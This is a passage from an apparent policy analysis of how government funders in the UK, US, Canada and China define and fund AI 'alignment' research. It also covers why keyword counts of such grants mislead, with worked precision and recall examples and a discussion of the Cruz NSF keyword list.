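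The names may matter more for recruitment, since a theorist searching for "alignment" could find the Alignment Project and miss AI Forge. But DARPA needs a distinctive name less, because it attracts applicants by approaching universities directly and offering large awards.

### Bills in Congress

Congress could create a named category by law, but the titles of the 2026 bills on AI research and governance use other terms, as the Action Plan does. The *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, from Senators Young and Cantwell, is meant to establish standards, metrics and evaluation tools and to support AI research and development. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, begins with the governance of frontier AI. The *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the House, begins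 with standards, testing and evaluations.

None of these bills mentions alignment in its title or stated purpose, but this is weak evidence about what they would fund, because a bill can fund a subject that appears only in its other clauses. An earlier House bill, the AI Advancement and Reliability Act of 2024, also used neutral wording. The science committee approved the bill, which would have set up a centre much like US CAISI to evaluate AI systems.

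The science committee is also preparing to renew the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which directs NSF to fund AI research and education. The renewal would be a natural place to name alignment as a research subject, though the committee's January briefing mentions only interpretability, control and robustness. Alignment research could also be funded through the AI Grand Challenges Act, introduced in the Senate on 9 February 2026. According to *AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026*, a bill summary from the American Institute of Physics, NSF's director would choose the grand challenges and award prizes for AI research. The director could therefore make alignment one of the challenges.

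## Other public calls that use the word, and what they mean by it

Two American agencies used the word "alignment" in funding calls before the Action Plan. DARPA built a 2022 programme around an "alignment score", and NSF made alignment a required goal in part of a 2023 call. Funders in Canada and China have used the word since. Depending on the call, an aligned system should match its user's intentions, an expert's judgement, a society's values or just the instruction it has been given.

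### Human intentions, and truth as well

NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023) offered large research centres $16–20 million each over four or five years. Under one theme, Strengthening AI, every proposal had to pursue three goals. The first was grounding, meaning that a system understands the concepts it works with. The second was "instructibility", meaning that a system changes its behaviour appropriately when people, including non-experts, give it feedback. The third was alignment, for which NSF wanted to judge systems by how well they match "expectations of objective truths in a domain", societal expectations and human intentions.

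Only the last of those standards is alignment in the usual sense, and the three can conflict. Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to write a sick note for an illness they don't have. A convincing note would do what the employee intends, but it would be false, and most people would disapprove of it. NSF required "rigorous plans to evaluate" alignment but didn't rank the standards, so applicants would have had to decide for themselves how to score the note.

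Including truth widens the category. A team that makes a model's medical answers more accurate improves its alignment by this definition, even if the model was already trying to do what its users wanted. But NSF also narrowed the category by warning that a plan that didn't promise to advance all three goals was "unlikely to be competitive". A team with excellent ideas about alignment but none about grounding would have little chance.

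NSF planned at least two institutes under this theme. Together they would cost at least $32 million, nearly as much as the whole Alignment Project. Much less than that would go to alignment, because each institute also had to work on the other two goals and run education and training.

When NSF announced the awards, it listed five institutes in areas including materials discovery, mental health and human-AI collaboration. Materials discovery had its own theme. NSF had suggested mental health as one of the uses for the Strengthening AI theme, so the mental health institute was probably funded under it.

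A second NSF programme, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, was arguably closer to alignment, but NSF described it in terms of safety. Its aim was to make AI systems robust to extreme events and to monitor them for unsafe behaviour. NSF and two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, put $10.9 million into it. A researcher working on AISI's control question would have found more to apply for there than in a call that listed alignment as a goal.

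### DARPA's alignment score

In DARPA's *In the Moment (ITM)* (2022), alignment means resemblance to a trusted person. DARPA wanted software that could make decisions in combat triage, the sorting of casualties by who should get treatment first. It chose triage because experts often disagree about it and there may be no right answer. Developers usually test an AI system against agreed answers, such as the names of objects in photographs. Without such answers, DARPA needed another reason to trust the software.

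Researchers start with a pool of medics or other experts whom the military already trusts and give them "probes", questions about what to do in a particular scenario. They use the answers to estimate attributes such as how much risk each person accepts, or whether the person looks for the best option or settles for one that is good enough. They then put the same kind of questions to the algorithm and score how closely its attributes match the experts', from 0 (no alignment) to 1 (full alignment).

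DARPA left the formula to the research teams. A simple one could add up the overlap between the experts' attributes and the algorithm's, Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of experts with attribute i and qᵢ is the share of the algorithm's decisions that show it. Suppose six of ten medics are cautious and four take risks. An algorithm that is always cautious scores min(0.6, 1) + min(0.4, 0) = 0.6. An algorithm that is cautious in 60% of its decisions and takes risks in the other 40% scores 1, although no medic mixes the two in this way.

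The score also depends on whom the algorithm is compared with. The always-cautious algorithm scores 1 against any one of the cautious medics and 0 against any of the others. DARPA allowed comparison with either a single person or a pool. It objected to developers of self-driving cars deciding during training how much risk the car will take, separately from the people who will use it, so it presumably wanted commanders to be able to choose a system that decides as they would.

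Matching people's decisions differs from doing what they intend. If every medic in the pool underestimates the same kind of injury, an algorithm that makes the same mistake will score well, although none of the medics intends to make it, and a better algorithm could score worse. DARPA would answer that it compares the algorithm only with people the military already trusts with these decisions, which is reasonable as long as they make mistakes less often than they disagree.

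DARPA and AISI also want alignment for nearly opposite purposes. AISI's definition requires an aligned system to stay under human oversight. DARPA wanted to know when a person could safely hand a decision to a system, and its call covers systems that act without anyone approving each choice. Turek (2024), the programme's manager, described the trust it sought as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm.

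DARPA (2023) chose Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research to build the algorithms and CACI to evaluate them. According to Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust*, its system uses language models to score each option against decision-making attributes that people have chosen. The evaluators have adopted the research field's own vocabulary. In *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, McVay, de Visser and colleagues describe the aim as AI that is "aligned to expert decision makers". Pluralistic alignment is work on systems that can reflect different people's values instead of one average.

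DARPA used "alignment" throughout the programme's public call in 2022, so it had no long-standing objection to the word. This doesn't explain why it preferred "control" for AI Forge in 2026.

### Human values in Canada

CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) listed AI alignment among its priorities and described it as alignment with "human values and norms, social institutions, and long-term societal goals". This is much broader than alignment with intent. A shopping assistant that always buys what its user asks for follows the user's intentions, but if millions of people use it and small shops close as a result, someone could argue that it conflicts with society's long-term goals.

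CIFAR left the definition open. Among other questions, it asked what value alignment means in "diverse sociocultural contexts" and how developers could put the answer into practice. It therefore required the lead researcher to come from the social sciences or humanities, but encouraged teams to include computer scientists.

The call opened on 3 October 2025 and offered up to C$70,000 a year for up to two years. Computing could make up at most a fifth of a project's costs, or C$28,000 on the largest grant, so few teams could have planned to train large models. Potential impact on society counted for 35% of the marks, and originality and significance for 25%, so a brilliant mathematics proposal with no clear social impact could score at most 65%.

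CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight, for a total of over C$1 million (Davidson, 2026, *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*). It also offered C$1 million towards Canadian awards in the Alignment Project, so it has spent similar amounts under two different definitions of alignment, although the eight projects could also be about governance or AI-generated content.

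Some Canadian work outside this call fits the usual sense of alignment better. In an earlier round, ten projects each received C$100,000 for one year, according to *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025). One of them, led by Yoshua Bengio, would examine the hidden reasons behind language models' decisions, according to CFJC Today's *Safety institute announces research projects as global focus shifts to AI adoption* (2025). Knowing those reasons would help people find out whether a model is doing what they intend.

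### Human values in China

The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), a state funder of basic research, included alignment in two calls in 2024. The first, *“生成式人工智能基础研究”专项项目申请指南*, opened in January and covered basic research on generative AI. It offered six projects 500,000 yuan each (about £55,000) for one year. One of its six research directions was strategies for aligning large models with values and safety. NSFC wanted techniques that fit "human value preferences" and make models less harmful and more effective. If NSFC funded one project in each direction, alignment received about £55,000.

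In December, NSFC accepted proposals for a much larger call on data science and the frontiers of AI, *“数据科学与人工智能前沿探索”专项项目申请指南* (2024). It offered 35 million yuan (nearly £4 million) for 10–15 two-year projects in twelve directions. One direction covered alignment with values and ethics, fairness, red-teaming (trying to provoke bad behaviour to find weaknesses) and the detection of AI-generated content. Applicants didn't have to cover everything in a direction, so a team could win funding under this one by building a detector for fake videos, without working on alignment.

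NSFC wrote of human preferences in its January call, and in its December call it didn't specify whose values and ethics it meant. Neither call defines "values" as those the Chinese state approves.

Chinese research defines alignment in different ways. *由心及智* (2025), a paper on what psychology can contribute to alignment, defines the aim as guiding AI systems towards goals set by a person or a group, which could be a patient, a company or a government. It draws on research about moral decisions, altruism and how people understand other minds, and acknowledges NSFC grants, though not necessarily from these calls. *CVC*, a collection of Chinese value rules for aligning language models, gives the word a more national meaning. It aims at "mainstream human values" but also objects to Western cultural bias in existing model tests.

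### Values the state approves

The clearest connection to state-approved values comes from a different Chinese funder, the National Office for Philosophy and Social Sciences. Its May 2025 call for bids on major research projects, *2025年国家社会科学基金重大项目招标公告* (2025), offered 600,000–800,000 yuan per project, and the office normally planned one or two projects on each topic. Topic 25 on the attached list (2025) is research on the value alignment of generative AI.

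The office required all the research to follow Xi Jinping Thought and to have the correct political direction and "value orientation". Universities had to check the political direction of bids before submitting them. Applicants could slightly reword a specific topic like this one but could not greatly reduce or change its content.

These rules cover every topic in the tender, including number 26, a history of the Great Wall. They set conditions on researchers and don't directly specify which values a chatbot should have. For topic 25, the practical difference is probably small. A philosopher who concluded that chatbots should help users question the party's authority would have trouble showing that the project had the correct value orientation. A researcher who studied how to measure a model's values, without recommending any, would have less trouble.

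Alignment in this sense can conflict with alignment in the usual sense. If a student asks a model for the strongest arguments against a government policy and it gives only arguments in favour, it has failed to do what the student intended. A funder that wanted AI to conform to state-approved values could still count that answer as a success.

### Following instructions in a product

Sometimes a funder wants alignment only because it makes a tool more useful. Shanghai's science and technology commission (2025) offered one team 1 million yuan to study corrosion in the materials of advanced nuclear reactors. The project includes research on fine-tuning a language model and on "instruction alignment", which means getting the model to follow specialists' instructions. For example, if an engineer asks for a table of corrosion rates in a particular molten salt, the model should produce that table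 rather than general text about salts.

That is a small case of AI doing what people intend, so it fits the usual definition well. But the commission's targets are a database of more than 1,000 entries and predictions over 85% accurate on new data. A team could meet both without learning anything about preventing a more capable system from pursuing the wrong goal. The commission drew up its topics after asking companies what they needed, which helps explain why it set targets for a working tool.

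In a call on business management, NSFC (2024) also asked how to improve the design of digital agents on the basis of "human value alignment". A company might reasonably want a sales agent that customers find honest and pleasant. An agent that increases profits by pressing elderly customers to buy warranties they don't need is harder to classify. The company may be satisfied with it, so whether it counts as aligned depends on whether the customers' values are considered too.

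### Matching images, genes and policies

Computer scientists also use "alignment" for matching data of different kinds. A system that searches photographs by description can turn each picture and caption into a list of numbers, then score how well they match by multiplying corresponding entries and adding the results. A photograph of a dog might become (0.8, 0.6) and the caption "a dog" (0.6, 0.8), which gives a score of 0.96. If the caption "a bus" becomes (−0.6, 0.8), its score with the same photograph is zero. Training raises the scores of correct pairs and lowers those of incorrect ones. A system can be well aligned in this sense and still help someone who plans to misuse the photographs it finds.

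In biology, alignment means lining up genetic sequences to see where they match. Lined up from the left, GATTACA and GATACA match in only three of their first six positions, because the second sequence is missing a T. Writing it as GAT-ACA, with a gap for the missing letter, makes six letters match. Software for this may use machine learning, but this kind of alignment is unrelated to making AI systems do what people want.

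The same document can use the word both in the research sense and in the administrative sense of agreement with a policy. In its call for AI institutes, NSF says other agencies may contribute to institutes whose activities "align with the priorities of those agencies". In the later announcement of the winners, it says the investment "aligns with the White House AI Action Plan". A reader can't tell from either sentence whether the institutes study AI alignment.

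NSFC's two 2024 calls on AI use different Chinese words for meanings that English can group under "alignment". They use *duiqi* for the alignment of AI models and *xiangfu* for budgets that agree with policy, and they describe the matching of text, images and video as association or interaction. An English translation could easily lose these distinctions, which would also make it harder to count grants by keyword.

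### Three proposals in eight calls

Suppose three teams want funding, and each calls its project alignment research.

The first team wants to make a chatbot more helpful with a better reward model, and has no plans to study dangerous behaviour. A reward model predicts which answers people prefer and scores the chatbot's answers during training. In a common version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b))), where a and b are the answers' scores. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the model predicts that 73% of people prefer A.

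The second team hopes to prove that the estimator in prover-estimator debate can run in polynomial time under a natural assumption. The third has a new method for matching images to text.

The table shows which calls would probably accept each project as described, based only on its subject. It does not account for deadlines or rules about nationality or seniority.

| Call | Helpful reward model | Proof about debate | Matching images to text |
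| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Unlikely | Yes | No |
| Safeguarded AI's 2026 cybersecurity call (UK) | No | No | No |
| AI Forge, first round (US) | If reworked | With a demonstration | No |
| Strengthening AI (US) | As part of an institute | As a small part | As part of an institute |
| In the Moment (US) | If retrained on experts | No | No |
| Generative AI call, January 2024 (China) | Yes | Unlikely | If it is a new architecture |
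| Data science and AI call, December 2024 (China) | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
| Catalyst Projects, October 2025 (Canada) | Unlikely | Unlikely | No |

The reward model has a surprisingly poor chance of funding from the Alignment Project. AISI lists training methods among its research areas, but a chatbot that gives better recipes has little bearing on collective security, and a more helpful chatbot could be more dangerous if the user is trying to build a weapon. The team would have a better chance if it tested whether its reward model also discourages the chatbot from hiding its mistakes, because the same habit could be dangerous in a more capable system.

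NSFC's January call is a better match because the foundation asked for effectiveness as well as harmlessness. In its December call, it mentioned safety, values, ethics and fairness under alignment, so the same project would need a new purpose eleven months later. For AI Forge, the team could present the reward model as a remedy for goal misspecification, since predicting what people want more accurately improves the training objective. DARPA would also want it to follow an operator's intent, which differs from pleasing the average customer.

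In the Moment would require a larger change. The team could replace customers' preferences with medics' decisions, but an ordinary reward model tends to turn disagreement into a single ranking. If 60% of medics prefer the cautious option, that option gets the higher score, and a system that always picks the highest-scoring option will always be cautious. In the earlier example, such a system had an alignment score of only 0.6.

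The debate proof answers one of AISI's open problems almost exactly as written, so the project would clearly qualify for the Alignment Project. Safeguarded AI also relies on proof, but the project would not qualify under its 2026 call. Even if the team wrote its theorem in a language that a computer can check, it would have no software component for the Red Team to attack.

AI Forge's challenge on checking science beyond human expertise is close to the proof's subject, but DARPA expects a demonstration within a year. NSFC's December call includes the principles of safety alignment for large models, and a theorist could argue that debate is one of them. The January call looks less promising because NSFC wanted alignment techniques that make training more stable and applications more reliable, and the proof alone would do neither.

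In the Moment clearly does not qualify, for a more basic reason. The debate theorem concerns claims that are true or false, such as whether a program has a security hole, but DARPA chose triage decisions because they may have no true answer for a debater to defend.

The Canadian call might let an economist lead the debate project, since economics counts as a social science. The team would still have to explain what an estimator's running time means for society, a question that carries over a third of the marks. The reward-model team could fit the call more naturally by asking a sociologist to lead a study of whose idea of helpfulness the model learns, but that would be a different project.

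Strengthening AI would not fund any of the three on its own, because NSF could return proposals under $16 million without review. The reward model would help an institute with instructibility and alignment. The proof would contribute less, since NSF asked for experimental evidence that systems respond to feedback and for plans to evaluate their alignment.

NSFC's December call would accept work on image matching, but under the directions for data and for models that handle several kinds of media, not the one for alignment. The January call might also accept it if the method involves a new neural network design. In Strengthening AI, image matching could help a system connect the word "dog" to pictures of dogs, which NSF would call grounding even if the team calls it alignment. NSF also welcomed methods that combine different kinds of data.

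## What goes wrong when alignment grants are counted by keyword

Suppose the image-matching team and the debate team both win grants. The first uses "alignment" in every other sentence of its public summary, while the second writes only about provers, estimators and running time. Anyone who searches the summaries for "alignment" will count the first grant and miss the second.

No one seems to have published a count of government alignment grants. The best evidence of how inaccurate a keyword count could be comes from counts of AI safety papers, a study of "trustworthy AI" grants, and a search for a different subject.

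### Codes, keywords and classifiers

Governments mostly measure research spending by giving each grant or budget line a category code and adding up the categories. NCSES, the US government's centre for science statistics, puts federal research and development at $199 billion in 2024, including $106 billion for national defence and $47 billion for health. Codes are quick to add up, but statisticians can only use them to answer questions that somebody had in mind when drawing up the list. DARPA's spending on AI Forge, for example, would presumably be hidden in the defence total.

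Codes for AI exist, but the totals depend on which heading is used. Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* puts NSF's AI-focused research at $400 million in 2024, with $494 million requested for 2025. NSF now reports over $700 million a year for "super intelligence". These figures are for different years, and the two headings probably also cover different grants.

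*LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analysed 221,425 public abstracts of funded grants from NSF, the US National Institutes of Health and UK Research and Innovation to study whether language models have changed how successful applicants write. Such a change could also affect keyword counts. If models tend to write that a project "aligns with" national priorities, hits for "align" could rise without any change in the research.

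Analysts can also search funding notices. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) describes a search of US notices for AI terms, followed by manual review. It identified 407 awards that funded AI or encouraged grantees to use it, and found that agencies promote AI in ways their aggregate reports don't capture.

The third method is to train a classifier on documents that people have labelled as relevant or not, then use it to label the rest. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, warn that keyword lists are time-consuming to maintain and can become outdated. For papers on developing large language models, they took a shortcut and asked a language model to summarise each paper in one sentence and then classify the summary.

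### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure how well any of these methods works. Precision is the share of flagged grants that are about alignment, and recall is the share of all alignment grants that the method flags.

In a hypothetical database of 10,000 AI grants, 100 concern alignment. The word "alignment" appears in 60 of those and in 900 others, where it refers to matching images to captions or to a project's fit with a national strategy. A search for the word returns 960 grants, with a precision of 6.25% (60/960) and a recall of 60% (60/100). An analyst who reported 960 alignment grants would overstate the number almost tenfold and still miss 40 real ones.

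If the analyst adds a second search term, "oversight", it appears in 65 of the alignment grants, and 45 of those also contain "alignment". It also appears in 550 of the other grants, and 30 of those contain "alignment" too. The analyst can count grants that contain either word or only those that contain both.

| Search | Hits | Right | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "alignment" | 960 | 60 | 6.25% | 60% |
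| "alignment" or "oversight" | 1,500 | 80 | 5.3% | 80% |
| "alignment" and "oversight" | 75 | 45 | 60% | 45% |

Searching for either word finds 20 more alignment grants but adds 520 wrong ones. Requiring both words removes most of the wrong grants but also loses 15 real ones. This second search returns 75 grants, but 30 of them are wrong, and 55 of the 100 real grants are missing. The total is fairly close to the true one, but anyone who used the list to see which universities or methods were getting the money would be badly misled.

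An analyst who knows both rates can calculate the true number of alignment grants as hits × precision ÷ recall, which here is 960 × 0.0625 ÷ 0.6 = 100. Reading a random hundred of the hits gives a rough estimate of precision. Recall is much harder to estimate, because the first search leaves out 9,040 grants and only one in 226 of those concerns alignment. Someone who read a random hundred of the omitted grants would have a 64% chance of finding none about alignment, and might conclude that the search had missed nothing.

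### The search for "woke" grants

The best-documented recent keyword count of research grants was about diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), not alignment. In October 2024, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee, working for Senator Ted Cruz, reported that 3,483 NSF grants worth over $2.05 billion promoted DEI or "neo-Marxist" ideas.

The staff started with 32,198 grants and 699 keywords and phrases. At least one of these appeared in 29,099 grants, or 90%, so requiring a single match barely narrowed the list. The staff removed grants with only one match and then applied a stricter test, under which "cultural bias" counted but "cultural" and "bias" in separate places did not. They again removed grants with only one match, and then looked for words with several meanings, such as "barrier" and "black". That left 3,514 grants. They read 1,461 of these individually and removed 31.

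*Weaponized metascience* (2025), a critique of the method, points out that removing single-match documents a second time should have no effect. Yet the first pass removed 3,118 grants and the second removed 5,715. There may be an innocent explanation, because the stricter test came between the passes and could have reduced many grants from several matches to one. The staff didn't publish the formula for that test, so outsiders can't easily check.

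The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science* contains the clearest measurement of the list's precision. The blogger read the abstracts of 100 grants chosen at random from the list and judged that 40 fitted the label, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit, so precision was 40%, or 60% counting the borderline cases. With a sample of 100, either figure could be off by about ten points by chance. The post did not measure recall, which would have required reading some of the 28,715 grants that the staff left off the list.

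The blogger estimated that about 90% of the wrong hits came from a sentence unconnected to the research. One project studied security flaws in devices that run without batteries, and its abstract ended with a promise of school outreach to promote "equitable outcomes for women in computer science". Applicants had a reason to write such sentences, because the law requires NSF to consider each project's broader impacts, including wider participation in science, as House Science Committee Democrats noted in their reply to the Cruz report.

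Other wrong hits came from words that mean different things in different fields. A study of beetle horns used "promote diversity" about the beetles. ProPublica found a biosensor project that seems to have made the list because its abstract used "POC", which can stand for "people of color", to mean "point of care". A study of how mint plants evolved apparently used "diversify" about the plants and "female" about a young scientist on the team.

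ProPublica also found that a project on flooding in Houston may have matched only because its abstract included NSF's standard description of the funding programme, which appeared in more than two dozen other grants on the list. A search for alignment grants could fail in the same way if a programme's standard text mentions alignment, because every grant that repeats the text would match.

The Democrats used the staff's own review to calculate a much lower error rate of 2%, or 31 of 1,461 grants. The review wasn't a random sample, since it included every grant over $1 million. But the gap between 2% and 40% is probably mainly because the staff accepted a sentence about outreach as evidence of DEI and the blogger didn't. The measured precision of a keyword list therefore depends on what the person checking it counts as a correct match.

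The Democrats also found that 14% of the award descriptions were duplicates. Duplicates can arise when several universities hold separate awards for one project, so counting awards can overstate the number of projects.

NSF went on to use the keywords to review grants. Michigan Public (2025) reported that staff were screening thousands of active grants with parts of the list, and the Democrats said NSF's leaders told staff to review about 10,000 grants that contained the keywords. The University of Florida's *Inside the Federal Keywords that Canceled Billions in Research Funding* reports that NSF later told a court it had taken its search terms directly from the Cruz report. The blogger estimated that one person could have read every abstract on Cruz's list in 34 hours.

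### Counts of AI safety papers

A classifier can do much better than counting keywords. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), part of a Georgetown University research centre, began with a definition that covers research on making AI systems perform their intended functions "with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes alignment with human values and intentions, robustness, explainability, bias, and the monitoring and control of AI systems, but excludes most work on privacy.

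According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff then labelled 2,806 papers by hand from their titles and abstracts. They also wrote 83 rules for guessing whether a paper was relevant, and trained a classifier on the combined guesses. Most of the rules matched keywords, text patterns or dates. The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. Aiken and colleagues reported higher precision for cybersecurity (80%) and language-model development (88%).

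With this classifier, ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* counted about 45,000 AI safety papers from 2018 to 2023, around 2% of all AI research. Correcting for false positives and missed papers gives 45,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 41,000, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The true total may be lower still. ETO's published scores imply that roughly three in ten of the papers in its test were about safety, a far higher share than in AI research generally, and precision usually falls as a subject gets rarer because there are more unrelated papers to include by mistake.

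*How much of ML research is about AI safety?* reports a higher share. It used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, based on title and abstract, and counted 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. The two studies cover different years and publications and probably define the field differently, so both figures could be reasonable.

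Counts of safety papers don't measure public funding. Google is among the biggest producers of such papers in ETO's data, and one grant can lead to ten papers or none.

### The nearest count of grants

*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, comes closest to a count of alignment grants. It covers "trustworthy AI", which it divides into interpretability, robustness, fairness and privacy. FAS searched the 2018–2022 awards of NSF's computing directorate for broad terms such as "machine learning", accepting many irrelevant results so as to miss very few relevant grants. The search returned about 1,000 grants a year. FAS then drew 100 at random from each year and sorted all 500 by hand.

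It estimated that 10–15% of the directorate's AI money went mainly to trustworthy AI, with about 6% for robustness and 2% each for interpretability and fairness. NSF spent nearly $800 million a year on AI, of which only about $20 million went to named programmes on the subject. If the directorate's share held across NSF, trustworthy AI received $80–120 million a year, and counting only the named programmes would have captured between a sixth and a quarter of it.

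FAS acknowledges that these figures are rough. If the true share of grants is 12%, a random sample of 100 will typically give a figure between 6% and 18%. Some of the 100 grants sampled each year also did not concern AI. FAS does not report having a second reader check the grants.

The choice of categories affects the total even more. Privacy grew from under 1% of AI funds in 2018 to over 6% in 2022, when it was the largest of the four categories. ETO's definition would exclude most of that money, cutting the 2022 total by about half. Alignment in the narrow sense must have received less than what remains, since much robustness research is about unfamiliar data or deliberate attacks.

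### Missing AI Forge and overcounting the Alignment Project

A search for the whole word "alignment" finds nothing in DARPA's first guide to AI Forge, although much of the control research the guide describes is alignment research under another name. A search for any word containing "align" finds two mentions of misalignment in the guide, but it also finds passages where DARPA only means agreement. On DARPA's programme page, the same search finds only an effort at "aligning government, academia, and industry" and a chance for companies to "align with U.S. policy priorities". An analyst who relied on that page would be right to include AI Forge, but would be doing so because of phrases unrelated to AI alignment.

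The awards may be harder to find than the call. GovSignals has listed no outcomes on its forum page, so there were no project summaries to search. A contractor negotiates the awards, so databases that list only the government's direct awards, like the data Cruz's staff used, may show the contractor instead of the universities.

With the Alignment Project, an analyst could count all 60 awards and the full £27 million. This would miss nothing in the programme and require no reading, but it would include any borderline projects the reviewers accepted. Under ETO's rules, a paper on a new variant of gradient descent, the standard training method, probably isn't safety research. The Stanford optimiser, a new training method meant to favour aligned models, would be a close call under that rule. If ten of the 60 projects fell outside the analyst's definition, precision would be 83%, and if those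 grants were of average size, the total would be about £4.5 million too high. An analyst who used alignment in the narrow sense would also have to remove the control projects.

A count of public money would also have to exclude company and charity contributions. Removing OpenAI's alone reduces the £27 million to £21.4 million. Because the £27 million also includes Canada's share, an analyst who adds a Canadian total to the British one could count the same grants twice.

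### What a sound count needs

An accurate count requires a published abstract for every grant, since a title like "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety" doesn't reveal much about the work. The analyst also has to state a definition, with rules for the awkward cases. ETO's definition is a good model because it requires, for example, that a paper's main subject qualify, so a short impact assessment at the end isn't enough. A rule like that would have removed most of the wrong hits from Cruz's list.

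Two people should then code the grants independently and publish how often they agree. Even with a detailed written definition, a second group of researchers who labelled 256 of ETO's papers agreed with the first labels 75% of the time.

For a rare subject, though, simple agreement is misleading. If two coders each mark 100 of the invented 10,000 grants as alignment, but have only 50 in common, they agree about 9,900 grants, or 99%. Yet they agree on only a third of the 150 grants that either of them marked. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for chance agreement with the formula (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₑ is 98.02%, so kappa is about 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

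None of this is very expensive. At the blogger's speed of 100 abstracts an hour, each coder could read all 10,000 in two and a half working weeks. Deciding whether a theorem about estimators counts as alignment would probably slow them down, but two people could still finish for much less than one average Alignment Project grant.

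## Whether the label sends money to the wrong projects

Even a perfect count of alignment grants wouldn't show whether funders chose the right projects. Funders can make three kinds of mistakes. An off-target grant pays for work that doesn't serve the funder's stated goal. A missed project would have served the goal, but the funder rejected it or defined the program's scope in a way that kept the team from applying. A redundant grant pays for useful work that the team would have done anyway with other money.

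Each charge needs different evidence. Anyone can look for off-target grants by reading the funded proposals, if the funder publishes enough of them. Finding missed projects requires reading the rejected proposals, which funders normally keep confidential. The proposal for a redundant grant can look flawless, so the only way to detect the redundancy is to find out what the team would have done without the money.

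An alignment fund that avoids researchers who might leave the subject can be more likely to pay for work that would have been funded anyway. A group that has studied debate between AI systems for years is a safe choice, but it is also the most likely to have other money for the work. An economist new to the subject probably wouldn't have started without the grant, but is more likely to return to ordinary economics.

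Whether a grant is off-target also depends on whose goal it should serve. In July 2025, Transformer wrote that the Alignment Project's £15 million looked small beside the £59 million for Safeguarded AI. ARIA has since moved that programme to cybersecurity, so a grant for a verified SSH server now serves ARIA's stated goal. Someone who had counted the £59 million as alignment funding might call that grant off-target, but they would be judging it by a label that ARIA hardly used.

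### Paying scientists to change direction

A funder that creates a category usually hopes that researchers will change what they work on. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) estimates the cost of getting them to do so, using data on how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) invited proposals on particular topics. The data ran from 2002 to 2009, according to *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein 2019), a summary of an earlier draft. Myers measured how close scientists' work was to a call for proposals by how much of the call's terminology appeared in their published abstracts.

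Scientists mostly applied for money to do what they already did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top percentile of similarity to a funding call affected whether a scientist applied roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. The size of the award mattered much less. According to the 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), getting a scientist to move one standard deviation in similarity required quadrupling the funds, an extra $1 million a year, which implies a starting amount of about $330,000 a year.

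One standard deviation is a modest change of direction. Dinerstein's example of such a change is a researcher who moves from a vaccine against one virus to a vaccine against another, using the same animals and approach. The abstract of the published version gives no dollar figure, but it concludes that even small changes of direction take a substantial amount of money. It adds that targeted calls may be worth the extra cost because the scientists who pursue them are more productive.

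The average Alignment Project grant is about $600,000 for up to two years, well short of an extra $1 million a year. Judging by medical researchers, the fund would mostly attract people who already worked close to alignment or could make their existing work look close. Medical researchers are an imperfect guide, though, because a complexity theorist doesn't need a new laboratory to change problems. AISI also brought the call closer to researchers' existing work by writing its open problems in the language of their fields. On Myers's evidence, this was probably a better way to recruit theorists than offering larger grants.

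AI Forge's cap of $1.5 million is large enough to cover Myers's premium, but only for twelve months. Dinerstein reports that many redirected scientists returned to their main interests once the award ended. This second-hand account from an advocacy group is weak evidence, but if it is right, DARPA may get a year of work on its challenges without gaining many long-term specialists.

Measuring direction by vocabulary also makes two scientists who describe the same research in different words look far apart, so some of the distance Myers measured between topics may be a difference in terminology.

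### When it pays to change only the words

Relabelling a project takes less work than changing its direction. An applicant gains from relabelling when pV > c, where p is the chance of winning, V is the grant's value to the applicant and c is the cost of adapting the proposal.

Suppose it takes three days, worth £1,500, to adapt an existing proposal to the Alignment Project's 1,200-word first form. If the applicant valued the average award of £450,000 in full, relabelling would be worthwhile at any chance of success above 0.33%. But researchers can't keep the money, and they have to do the work. If the award is worth a tenth of its face value to them, the threshold rises to 3.3%. The overall success rate was at most 7.5%, so reviewers would have to cut a relabelled proposal's chances by more than half before relabelling stopped being worthwhile.

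Three days is little compared with the time scientists already spend seeking funding, which *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024) puts at 66 of 260 working days a year. Language models have presumably made rewriting even quicker. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how much applicants to NSF and NIH used them by comparing their abstracts with versions that a model had rewritten. Removing 139 promotional words from the analysis barely changed the estimates, and the new figures had correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 with the originals. Reviewers therefore can't expect to spot a machine-adapted proposal by its promotional words alone.

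The same study cites earlier findings that promotional language is associated with winning grants. The language may not be the cause, since researchers with better ideas may also write about them more boldly. *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science*, which compared tens of thousands of funded and unfunded applications to three funders, suggests that such language can help communicate the merits of innovative ideas.

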